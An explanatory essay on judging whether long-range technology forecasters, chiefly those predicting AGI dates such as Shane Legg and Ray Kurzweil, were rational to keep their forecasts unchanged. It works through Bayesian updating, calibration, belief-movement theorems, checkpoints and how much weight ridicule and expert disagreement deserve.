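# When refusing to update a long-range technology forecast is rational and when it is not

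## What it means to hold a long-range forecast

A long-range technology forecast is a claim, made a decade or more ahead, about when some machine or technique will exist. Many forecasters revise such claims over time, but a few keep restating the same date or probability for many years. A forecast maintained this way is a held forecast.

The two best-known current examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the cognitive work people can do, though definitions differ. At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that he had spent the past ten years predicting roughly human-level AGI for 2025. He now gives even odds of a "minimal" version by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has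 named 2029. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interpreted one of his remarks as moving the date to about 2032, Kurzweil wrote to him that he had "not revised and not redefined" the prediction, as Marcus (2024) reported in *clarification from ray kurzweil*.

It is easy to confuse whether the forecasters were reasonable to hold their date, given what people knew each year, with whether AGI arriving on time would show that they had skill. Someone who stakes a house on one roulette number and wins has still made a bad bet. In the same way, a forecaster can hold a date out of stubbornness and turn out right, or hold it for good reasons and turn out wrong. Whether the forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence and reasoning available at the time, not on what happened afterwards.

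### Credence and evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. An update is a change of credence in response to new information, and the information can be as dull as another year having gone by without the event. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H) is the credence before the evidence came in, and P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

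Suppose an engineer in 2010 gives a credence of 0.25 to the claim that driverless taxis will serve a dozen large cities by 2030. She puts the probability that a test car will cross a city unaided by 2015 at 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A car does so in 2014. The overall probability of that was 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30, so her new credence should be 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5.

The strength of that evidence is the ratio of 60% to 20%, which is 3. This is called the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easier with odds. Hers were 1 to 3 in favour, and multiplying by 3 makes them 1 to 1. An event's absence can also be evidence, if the claim made the event more likely. Had 2015 passed with no such drive, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or one half, and her credence should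 have dropped to about 0.14.

A forecaster who judges that a piece of news was about as likely whether the forecast is right or wrong should not update on it, because its likelihood ratio is 1. A forecast can also end up unchanged after several updates that cancel out. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 followed by a ratio of one third returns a credence to exactly where it began. But Bayes' rule does not determine the ratios. Two people can both apply it correctly and still disagree, because one thinks a failed product launch was likely whether or not the forecast is right and the other thinks it is strong evidence against the forecast.

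The rule also does not supply the starting credence. People often take it from the base rate, which is how often similar forecasts have come true or similar events have happened. If 10 of 40 comparable predictions came true by their dates, 0.25 is a sensible starting credence. It is difficult to decide which predictions are comparable. The same forecast might belong with predictions about AI, predictions by engineers about their own field, and predictions more than twenty years out, and these classes may have different records.

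### Scoring what people predicted

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

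The Brier score measures the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. In the version that runs from 0 to 2, the scorer takes the probability given to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squares the results and adds them up. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. A 100% forecast of something that does not happen scores 2, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Over many days the umbrella-town forecaster averages 0.42, only a little better than someone who says 50% every day.

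Both measures require a probability and an outcome, and calibration requires many of each. Long-range forecasters tend to have few outcomes because their forecasts take so long to resolve.

### Four things "not updating" can mean

When people say that a forecaster "never updated", they may have in mind any of four quite different habits.

Holding a forecast can mean leaving the published version unedited so that others can score it later. A forecaster who does this can still change their mind as much as they like. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, did both in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The post reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of existing, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that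 a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. The group dated the post, listed its reasons and put the old date beside the new one, so anyone can go back and score both.

Another habit is keeping the same date. Headlines track this date, but a year alone is less informative than it looks because it may be the forecaster's most likely year, their average, or something else. When Legg quantified his beliefs in 2009, his most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028 because the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled it up. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He said explicitly that he had not become more pessimistic. An observer who recorded "2025" one year and "2028" the next would have seen a three-year slip even though his opinion had not changed.

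The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast as unchanged when the event it predicts has changed. The Decoder describes Legg's "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Whether 2028 is still the same forecast depends largely on whether he meant minimal AGI by "roughly human level" in 2009. Kurzweil, at least, addressed the question of definition directly. In his message to Marcus, he kept his definition, AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and explained that his remark had been about matching the best human poets, which he considers a higher bar.

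A forecaster can also keep the same probability that the technology will arrive by a given date. Bayes' rule applies directly to this way of holding a forecast, and the example below shows that keeping the probability constant for long requires some explanation.

Finally, holding a forecast can mean keeping the same model, that is, the same account of what drives the technology and what still stands in its way. In 2009, Legg thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. He saw finding the right algorithms as the remaining task, and guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill the role that the cortex plays in the brain. Any of those claims could turn out to be wrong without the forecast date of 2025 changing.

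The AI Futures Project revised its forecast over months, which is far from holding one for decades, but its revisions show how loosely a forecast's date and model are tied. In April the forecasters mostly kept their method and changed its inputs. The main input was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The date moved by more than a year. By August the forecasters doubted that measure, because it was unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would amount to full coding automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures,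 AI revenue and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They preferred uplift, which they extrapolated from its doubling time. This time the dates barely moved.

In an invented example, a physicist called Ana publishes a forecast in 2000 that gives a 10% chance that a fusion plant will be selling electricity to a grid by 2020, and a 50% chance by 2040. Her model is that one large international reactor will prove the design and power companies will copy it. In 2020, no such plant exists.

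If Ana keeps her model and has learned only that twenty years have passed without a plant, her probability of a plant by 2040 has to fall. The 10% she had placed before 2020 is now ruled out. Of the remaining 90 points, 40 lie between 2020 and 2040, so the probability is now 40/90, or about 44%, down from 50%.

Or suppose she now thinks the big reactor is far behind schedule, but expects small private firms with better magnets to make up the lost time, and the two changes happen to cancel. She still says 50% by 2040. A journalist would write that she had not changed her mind in twenty years, even though she had completely changed her view of how fusion would happen. She might also keep naming 2040 in interviews as the single most likely year, while privately giving only a 30% chance that the plant will be running by then. In any of these cases, she can leave the page from 2000 as it was and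 add a new dated entry underneath. She could also quietly change "2040" to "2045" on the old page, but then nobody could score her forecast.

The question "did she update?" can't be answered until someone specifies what was supposed to change. Leaving the old page unchanged is good practice for everyone, and keeping the same date is almost uninformative by itself. The probability and the model are the things worth arguing about, because new evidence can support or undermine them.

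### Why one date, or one result, settles so little

Kurzweil wrote in a description of his 2025 MIT lecture, quoted in MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, that computers will reach human-level intelligence "by 2029". This forecast can turn out true or false, but it cannot be well or badly calibrated, because calibration compares probabilities with frequencies and a bare date includes no probability. Suppose two forecasters both tell audiences "2029", one meaning a 95% chance by then and the other a 50% chance. If human-level AI arrives in 2031, the first would get a Brier score of about 1.8, close to the worst possible. The second would get 0.5 and could fairly say that the forecast had been about right.

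A forecast with a probability attached can be scored, but one score is little evidence of how reliable the forecaster's probabilities are. Even ten scores can mislead. If someone's "70%" predictions really come true only half the time, there is still about a 17% chance that seven or more out of ten will come true. Giving probabilities for a full range of dates doesn't solve this, because they all depend on when the same technology arrives and so are not separate tests.

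People who score forecasts quite often mistake one point in a probability distribution for the whole prediction. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry on an anonymous website that tracks AGI predictions, lists 2018 as his predicted arrival date and marks the prediction incorrect because that year passed without human-level AI. In the 2011 interview that the entry cites, Legg had given a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, barring a global catastrophe. His median was the same as in 2009, though the distribution's later tail was a good deal longer. A 10% forecast for something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.02, which is among the better scores a forecaster can get.

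People who take probabilities seriously can make the same mistake. In *So... how did I do for my 2011 predictions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a forecaster reviewed a year of predictions, including a 67% chance that a 96-year-old grandmother would live through the year and a 5% chance that the fifth *A Song of Ice and Fire* novel would be published. The grandmother died, the book came out, and the forecaster marked both predictions "wrong". But a third of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 67% predictions fail. The grandmother's death favours a rival who had said 50% by only about 1.5 to 1, whereas the book's publication favours such a rival by 10 to 1. A single miss is weak evidence against a moderate probability and stronger evidence against an extreme one, so it should count more against a forecaster who claimed near-certainty about a date.

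One success is also limited evidence of skill. Suppose that one in ten people who publish dates for new technologies is skilled, that a skilled forecaster's date comes right 60% of the time, and that an unskilled one's comes right 20% of the time. These numbers are made up, but they are generous about how common skill is and how much it helps. After one success, the chance that the forecaster is skilled rises from 10% to 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that the forecaster is unskilled and got lucky.

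Even the 25% holds only if someone picked out the forecaster before the result was known. If a thousand people name different years and the public hears only about the one who was right, it was close to certain that somebody would be right, with or without skill, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a practice by its successes because its failures are no longer visible.

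To judge a held forecast, a reader needs the exact claim and its definition, the probability attached to it, a dated record of each restatement, and the model behind it, including anything the model implied should have happened by now. The reader also needs some estimate of how strongly later news counted for or against the claim and, if the forecast came true, a rough idea of how many other people were predicting dates.

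## Working out how far a forecast should have moved

A forecaster who predicts the same date for fifteen years sees a lot of news in that time, and observers rarely learn how she interpreted each item. They can still estimate how far her forecast should have moved, because probability theory limits what people can expect their own future opinions to be.

### The averaging rule

Today's credence has to equal the average of the credences the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how probable she thinks each of them is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named the rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

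P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The engineer with the driverless taxis began with a credence of 0.25, which had a 0.30 chance of rising to 0.5 and a 0.70 chance of falling to about 0.14. The weighted average of the two later credences is 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.25, the same as her starting credence. If the average had been 0.35, she would already have had a reason to raise her credence to 0.35.

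New evidence can move a forecast, but the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyst who wonders whether a process succeeds exactly half the time or at some unknown rate. She starts at 50% for each, and after five successes in a row she raises her probability for the unknown rate to 84%. She now thinks a sixth success is about 80% likely. A success would raise her 84% to 90%, and a failure would lower it to 60%. On average these changes cancel exactly, and the same would be true if she looked ahead over the next 100 billion trials instead of one. Metodiev and colleagues argue that if just imagining the possible results gives her cause to change her mind, her original model was faulty or incomplete.

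Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 between two forecasts gives no reason to shift credence from one to the other, but it can still count against a third. A forecast of human-level AI in 2028 competes with forecasts of 2040, 2100 and never. A program that holds a fluent conversation might be about as probable if human-level AI arrives in 2028 as if it arrives in 2040, and much less probable if it never arrives. Seeing such a program should then move credence from "never" to the other dates, with little effect on the relative probability of 2028 and 2040.

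The rule also forbids counting every outcome as support. Yudkowsky's example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. An evil life proved a woman guilty, and so did a good life, because witches were believed to fake virtue. A technology forecaster can make the same mistake by treating an investment boom as a sign that the machine is near and a bust as a sign that serious researchers can finally make progress. If she would raise her credence because of a boom, she has to lower it when there is a bust instead.

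A forecaster can lower her credence without giving up the forecast. In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that comes up heads 95% of the time. Someone with the correct theory of the coin will still see tails about once in twenty throws, and should become slightly less confident each time. A forecaster who can't name anything in fifteen years that lowered her credence, even briefly, has either had extraordinarily lucky evidence or failed to count some of it.

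### How much movement to expect

The averaging rule doesn't specify how much a credence should move before the answer is known. The economists Augenblick and Rabin found a simple formula for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They measure belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero once the answer is known.

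Their theorem is that, for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected belief movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes a few lines. If a credence goes from p to q in one step, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the averaging rule, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the theorem. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so the forecast's expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

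Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the claim that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%, so expected movement should be 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is a tail, the credence drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is a head, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so their movements average 3/16.

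Three imaginary forecasters who all start at 50% might do the following:

| Credence over time | Belief movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% until the event happens, then 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50, 60, 70, 85, 100% | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 50, 80, 30, 75, 50% | 0.605 | 0 |

The second forecaster's movement is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225. The third's is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0625, yet she is no more certain than when she began.

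A single path can't establish that the first forecaster is rational, the second too slow and the third too jumpy, because the theorem is about averages. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election, with a tiny chance of a gaffe each day and a 50% chance of getting through the whole campaign. Each quiet day raises a rational observer's credence slightly. If he wins, her path consists entirely of small upward steps and her total movement is close to zero. If he makes a gaffe, her credence collapses in one day, and these large movements bring the average up to what the theorem requires. The second forecaster may have moved so little for the same reason as the observer who sees the politician win.

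For this reason no single path can show that someone moved too little, though too much movement is easier to detect. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and Augenblick and Rabin's numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31. When the third forecaster's question resolves, the last jump will add 0.25, bringing her total to 0.855, more than three times the expected amount but still under 1.31.

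An observer has to pool many forecasts to detect too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the total movement of 200 independent forecasts starting at 50% should average 50, and should lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. With 20 forecasts, the same conservative method gives no lower limit. Their more sensitive test needs a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb. A forecast that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average, so the test needs about a dozen resolved forecasts, more than someone known for predicting one date decades away will ever supply.

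The test also misses some failures that matter for held forecasts. When the forecast is exactly 50%, the term 2p − 1 is zero, so the movement in the next step equals the reduction in uncertainty whatever the forecaster does. The match in the first row of the table is therefore not evidence that she updated well. A person who ignores a piece of evidence can still pass, because her credences look just like those of someone who never received it. The theorem can be used to detect inconsistent opinions, but the opinions of a forecaster who stopped reading the news in 2010 may still be consistent.

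The theorem can still be used to question someone whose credence stayed flat. Imagine a forecaster who gives 30% to some technology by 2030 and expects that ten years of research will leave her at either 70% or 10%. To average 30%, she must give the first outcome a one-in-three chance. Her expected movement over the decade is then 0.08, and so is her expected reduction in uncertainty. If she is still at 30% ten years later, she did not learn what she expected to from the research. Perhaps the experiments were never run, or their results cancelled out. A flat forecast is coherent if little information arrived, but a forecaster who calls the decade a revolution in the field can't also claim that she learned almost nothing relevant to her forecast from it.

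How often she should have moved depends on how the information arrives. If it arrives in steps of one percentage point, each step adds 0.0001 to movement, so a forecast that starts at 50% should take 2,500 steps on average to resolve. A reply to the post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes the opposite case. Suppose someone puts a 50% chance on a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no warning signs beforehand. Her credence should move by about a tenth of a percentage point or less in a typical week. The expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is only 0.5, because a change that large happens only if the catastrophe does.

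### Why a good forecast can drift one way

Many people take the averaging rule further and conclude that a rational forecast should be as likely to go up next as down. Yudkowsky suggested this in a Facebook post about the forecasting platform Metaculus. He complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and said that a better reasoner would have jumped ahead years earlier, after which their opinions would follow a random walk.

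Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, answers that the rule fixes only the average of the later credences, not the shape of their distribution. If the possible changes are lopsided, the direction of the next one can be predictable. His clearest example is forecasting whether an event that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. Each day without a death leaves fewer days for one, so tomorrow's forecast will very probably be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher. Forecasters who anticipate the drift by going straight to zero become overconfident. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* also concludes that this kind of drift is consistent with the averaging rule, even though it appears to break it.

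Lewis thinks that drift is common even without a deadline. In January 2022, a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning that year's French presidential election. If she thought he was likely to win, she should have thought the next poll or scandal was more likely to help him than hurt him. In Lewis's example, good news would move her forecast to 63% and bad news would move it to 54%. Those figures average 60% if good news is twice as probable as bad, so she could coherently think her forecast would probably rise. In most elections like this one, her forecast would rise in a series of small steps, and an observer might wrongly accuse her of updating too slowly.

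Yudkowsky's suspicion is still partly justified. Slow forecasters produce steady drift more reliably than prompt ones, so a long run of changes in one direction should make an observer slightly more suspicious that the forecaster is slow. Lewis suggests checking this against the forecaster's track record on many questions. A slow forecaster's first forecasts will be well calibrated, but her later ones will be increasingly underconfident because she has not fully updated on what she has learned.

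Lewis also warns against feeling vindicated when everyone else moves towards your view. Suppose the consensus is 90% on each of ten questions and is right about the odds, so that nine of the events happen. Someone who said 99% each time will see the crowd move towards her view on nine of the ten questions. But her average Brier score is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180, because she loses more on the one miss than she gains on the other nine. A forecaster who named an early date and then saw rival forecasts move earlier is in a similar position. The movement is some evidence about the date, but it doesn't measure her skill.

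The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies the same reasoning to fears about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He agrees with Lewis that the direction of an update can be predictable, and he thinks people should usually expect to move towards what they now believe. But in some cases they should expect to move away from it. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's credence in dying is 8%. She should expect to find no sign and raise her credence to 10%, even though she still thinks she will probably live. On the day of a car trip, the chance of an accident rises as departure approaches and nobody cancels, then falls as the miles go by.

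Carlsmith points out that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will ever grow x-fold. If someone at 5% thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 6 percentage points to her expected future credence, which has to equal her current 5%. This limit matters most for people who dismissed a forecast. A critic who gave 1% to human-level AI by 2030, and who now gives 20%, has made a move that she should have thought at most 5% likely. Either she met very surprising evidence or she had not thought carefully about the 1%. The limit also applies to believers. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a date should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

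Carlsmith noticed that he had made a version of this mistake. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems existing by then at 65%. Together those figures implied that he would, on average, put the risk at only about 8% once he saw such systems. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he concluded that the 5% had been too low. This reasoning only works for someone who trusts her later judgement. A nervous flyer who knows she will overestimate the danger once she is on board should not raise her estimate now, and neither should a forecaster who expects to get swept up in the next wave of hype.

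### Legg's 2011 forecast without any news

On 31 December 2011, Shane Legg wrote that he was again leaving unchanged his forecast for human-level AGI, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely year) of 2025. These two figures are enough to calculate how the forecast would have changed if the only news since then had been that AGI had not arrived.

A log-normal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. It cannot go below zero, and it has a long tail on the right, which suits a waiting time. Two numbers fix its shape: μ sets the median and σ sets the spread. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), the median is e^μ and the mode is e^(μ − σ²). Legg's post did not specify when the clock starts. Counting from 2011, which is an assumption, his mean is 17 years and his mode 14. Dividing the first by the second gives

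17/14 = e^(1.5σ²),

so σ² is about 0.129 and σ about 0.36. The median is then 17/e^0.065, or 15.9 years, which is close to the start of 2027.

By 2023, 12 years in, 21.5% of this distribution's probability was on dates that had already passed. Ruling those dates out leaves 78.5%. The new median splits that remainder in half, so it falls where the original cumulative curve reaches 21.5% + 39.2%, or 60.7%. The curve reaches that level at 17.6 years, which moves the median to 2028.6. By 2026, 43.3% of the probability is on past dates. The same method puts the new median where the curve reaches 71.7%, which is at 2030.6.

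| Year of looking, with no AGI yet | Most likely year | Median | Mean | Chance by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2025 | 2026.9 | 2028.0 | 57% |
| 2023 | 2025 | 2028.6 | 2029.9 | 45% |
| 2026 | the next one | 2030.6 | 2032.0 | 24% |

Fifteen years without AGI should have pushed Legg's median back by less than four years. From the start, his curve gave about a 57% chance that AGI would not have arrived by this point, so its absence is only weak evidence against his forecast.

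If the median stays fixed, however, other evidence must have moved it back to the original date. A forecaster who started with this curve and learned nothing else would in 2023 have given AGI only a 36% chance of arriving by her original median. She would have needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of the earlier dates to return to 50%, and a ratio of about 3 to say "50% by 2028" in 2026. Keeping the date is then an update, and the forecaster should be able to say what evidence led to it. The Decoder reported that Legg currently gives even odds of a "minimal" AGI by 2028, which fits this description if minimal AGI is what he was forecasting in 2011.

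Unlike the median, the most likely year (the mode) stays the same when early years are ruled out, because this removes the left side of the curve and leaves the peak where it was. Legg could therefore have kept naming 2025 as his mode until 2025 without any good news. A forecaster can keep the same mode for fourteen years without learning anything, but keeping the same median that long amounts to claiming to have learned something.

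These results depend on the width of the curve, and Legg's own statements imply different widths. The reconstruction has a 90% range of about 2020 to 2040, only slightly wider than the range he gave in 2009, which the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). The three probabilities from Legg's 2011 interview fit a much wider curve, a log-normal with a median of 17 years and a σ of about 0.67. On that curve, non-arrival alone moves the median to about 2033 as of 2023 and to nearly 2036 as of 2026, when restoring even odds of arrival by 2028 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost 7. A forecaster who starts out less certain has more of her remaining probability far in the future, so the same years without arrival should move her date further.

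The average date of a wider forecast should also be expected to move more. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected dates can't be judged on its own, because almost any series could be rational for someone with wide enough uncertainty. When the uncertainty is known, a version of their theorem implies that the expected sum of squared changes in the average date equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. For the narrower reconstruction of Legg's forecast, the variance was about 40 squared years in 2011 and would fall to zero once AGI arrived. Over that period, the expected movement in his average date was therefore equivalent to something like ten moves of two years each, or a single move of a little over six years.

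Under a different starting model, the same years without AGI would be stronger evidence against its arriving soon. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains an approach that treats each calendar year as one attempt at AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success. Every failed year is evidence that the chance is low. If the first attempt has a 1 in 100 chance and the forecaster updates at the standard rate for this kind of model, then after 50 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 150. On Legg's reconstructed curve, the chance for the next year rises, from about 2% in 2018 to 9% in 2023 and 13% in 2026. The Epoch AI model describes a search that might be hopeless, while Legg's assumes that researchers are working through a task of roughly known size. People who disagree about whether Legg should have moved his forecast often disagree about which model AI research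 resembles, and the number of years without AGI doesn't settle that question.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is an event that should happen before a forecast's final date if the forecast's reasoning is right. Checkpoints can help because they provide evidence about that reasoning long before the final date. For example, in the same 2011 post, Legg said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

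Legg did not say how strongly this should count, so the following probabilities are made up. Suppose such a system had an 80% chance of appearing by the end of 2019 if AGI was going to arrive by 2028, and a 40% chance if it was not. Once 2019 has ended without AGI, the narrower curve gives a 56% probability of AGI by 2028, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. If the proto-AGI has appeared, the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, and the probability rises to 72%. If it has not appeared, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, and the probability falls to 30%. People could therefore check the 2028 forecast in 2019, and the two possible results would leave its probability 42 percentage points apart. By comparison, those eight years without AGI lowered the probability by about one point.

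The calculation also shows that a forecaster has to pick a checkpoint her critics don't expect to be reached. If sceptics had also thought the proto-AGI 80% likely, the ratio would have been 1 and its arrival would have given nobody a reason to change their forecast. The forecaster also has to define the checkpoint before the result is in. Legg describes one system with all of these abilities, and a reader who accepted four separate programs, each with one of them, could reach the opposite verdict from the same facts.

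Checkpoints can measure pace as well as success or failure. Lifland and colleagues reviewed the predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, and judged that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its start would take about 2.2 to 2.9 years. A forecaster who learns this halfway through has a reason to move the date later, even if no checkpoint has failed outright.

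One checkpoint can also move different parts of a forecast in opposite directions, and reducing the forecast to a single date loses most of that information. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress. When it did not, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He also saw a reasonable case for raising the probability of automation by 2033, because progress had followed a fairly fast trend, which made the trend more trustworthy, but he thought the downward updates outweighed it.

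Some forecasts legitimately have no checkpoints. Drivers seldom get much warning of a car accident, and Carlsmith accepts that some dangers from AI might be like that. He objects to holding that view while still counting signs that support the forecast. He recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A forecaster who expects no visible signs before the breakthrough can reasonably keep her forecast steady through years of disappointing demonstrations, apart from the slow adjustment for time, but she also has to keep it steady when a demonstration is impressive.

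## Deciding whether ridicule and expert disagreement are evidence

People who keep forecasting an early date for human-level AI have faced both ridicule and expert disagreement. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people worried about such machines arriving within a few decades, while elsewhere the subject was "ignored or considered science fiction". Ridicule and disagreement could each be evidence against the forecast. How much each should count depends on how much more often people react that way to wrong forecasts than to right ones.

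### Ridicule as a signal

Suppose critics would mock a forecast with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.8 if it is right. The likelihood ratio of mockery is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so a forecaster who is 50% confident and gets mocked should lower her confidence to 0.8/1.7, or about 47%. Mockery is weak evidence here because it was likely either way. Not being mocked would be stronger evidence, since a right forecast has a 20% chance of escaping mockery and a wrong one only 10%. If nobody mocked her, she should raise her confidence from 50% to about 67%.

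How much ridicule should lower a forecaster's confidence depends on who it comes from. Most people judge a forecast by how strange it sounds, and a human-level machine sounds about equally strange whether it is twenty years away or two hundred, so their ridicule is weak evidence about the date. Ridicule from a specialist who has read the forecaster's argument is stronger evidence. If he would scoff at 60% of wrong forecasts in his field and 20% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is one third, and his scoffing should lower her confidence from 50% to 25%.

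The number of critics matters only if they judge the forecast independently. Ten independent mockers with the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would bring her down to about 24%. If nine of them are repeating a joke they heard from the first, and would have repeated it whether or not the forecast was right, their likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at the 47% she reached after the first. Partial copying also removes most of the information. If a second critic copies the first nine times out of ten and otherwise judges for himself, the chance that he joins in is 99% for a wrong forecast and 98% for a right one, so his mockery lowers her credence by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

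Ridicule counts in a forecast's favour only if critics mock right forecasts at a higher rate than wrong ones. Some forecasters treat ridicule as a good sign because people also laughed at ideas that later succeeded. A few famous examples can't establish that higher rate, since hardly anyone remembers the mocked ideas that failed.

A forecaster should treat an objection differently if it contains a new reason. Suppose she reached 50% without considering whether there will be enough data to train the machine, and a critic points out that the data may run out. She decides there is a 40% chance that he is right, in which case her forecast has only a 20% chance of coming true. Her credence should fall to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%, even if the critic was rude and everyone else in the room took her side. Unlike a joke, his objection also gives her something to investigate, and if data turns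 out to be plentiful, she can go back to 50%.

If a forecaster's 50% estimate already allowed for a data shortage, hearing that objection for the twentieth time should barely change it. But critics often mix insults with arguments. If she has spent years ignoring the insults, she may stop reading her critics altogether and miss their arguments.

### When equally informed people disagree

Expert disagreement is harder to set aside than ridicule, because the experts may have considered the same evidence and drawn a different conclusion. Philosophers have mostly argued about a simplified case in which the person who disagrees is a "peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning.

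In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga describes two equally good judges of horse races who watch the same race and disagree about which horse won. He thinks each should give the other's verdict as much weight as her own, which leaves both at 50%. He argues that otherwise, a judge who sided with herself in every disagreement could conclude after a hundred races that she had usually been right and was therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the results.

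David Christensen defends a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends with equally good records calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43. She can't discount her friend's answer just because she calculated $43, since her own arithmetic is in dispute. Any reason for trusting her friend less has to be independent of that arithmetic.

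Thomas Kelly objected in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that a view like this gives opinions too much weight compared with the evidence behind them. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and another misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the first abandons a correct conclusion because the second made a mistake. On Kelly's view, the first may stay at 20%. But the person at 80% feels just as entitled to stay there. Kelly's view implies that only one of them is reasonable, but neither can use it to find out which.

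A lone forecaster facing a whole field is in a worse position than either friend at the restaurant. Suppose she and each expert independently have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If one expert disagrees with her, her confidence in her answer should be 50%. If ten disagree, it should be about 2.5%. If those ten are only repeating the opinions of two influential teachers, it should be 40%. Independence matters here for the same reason it does with mockery.

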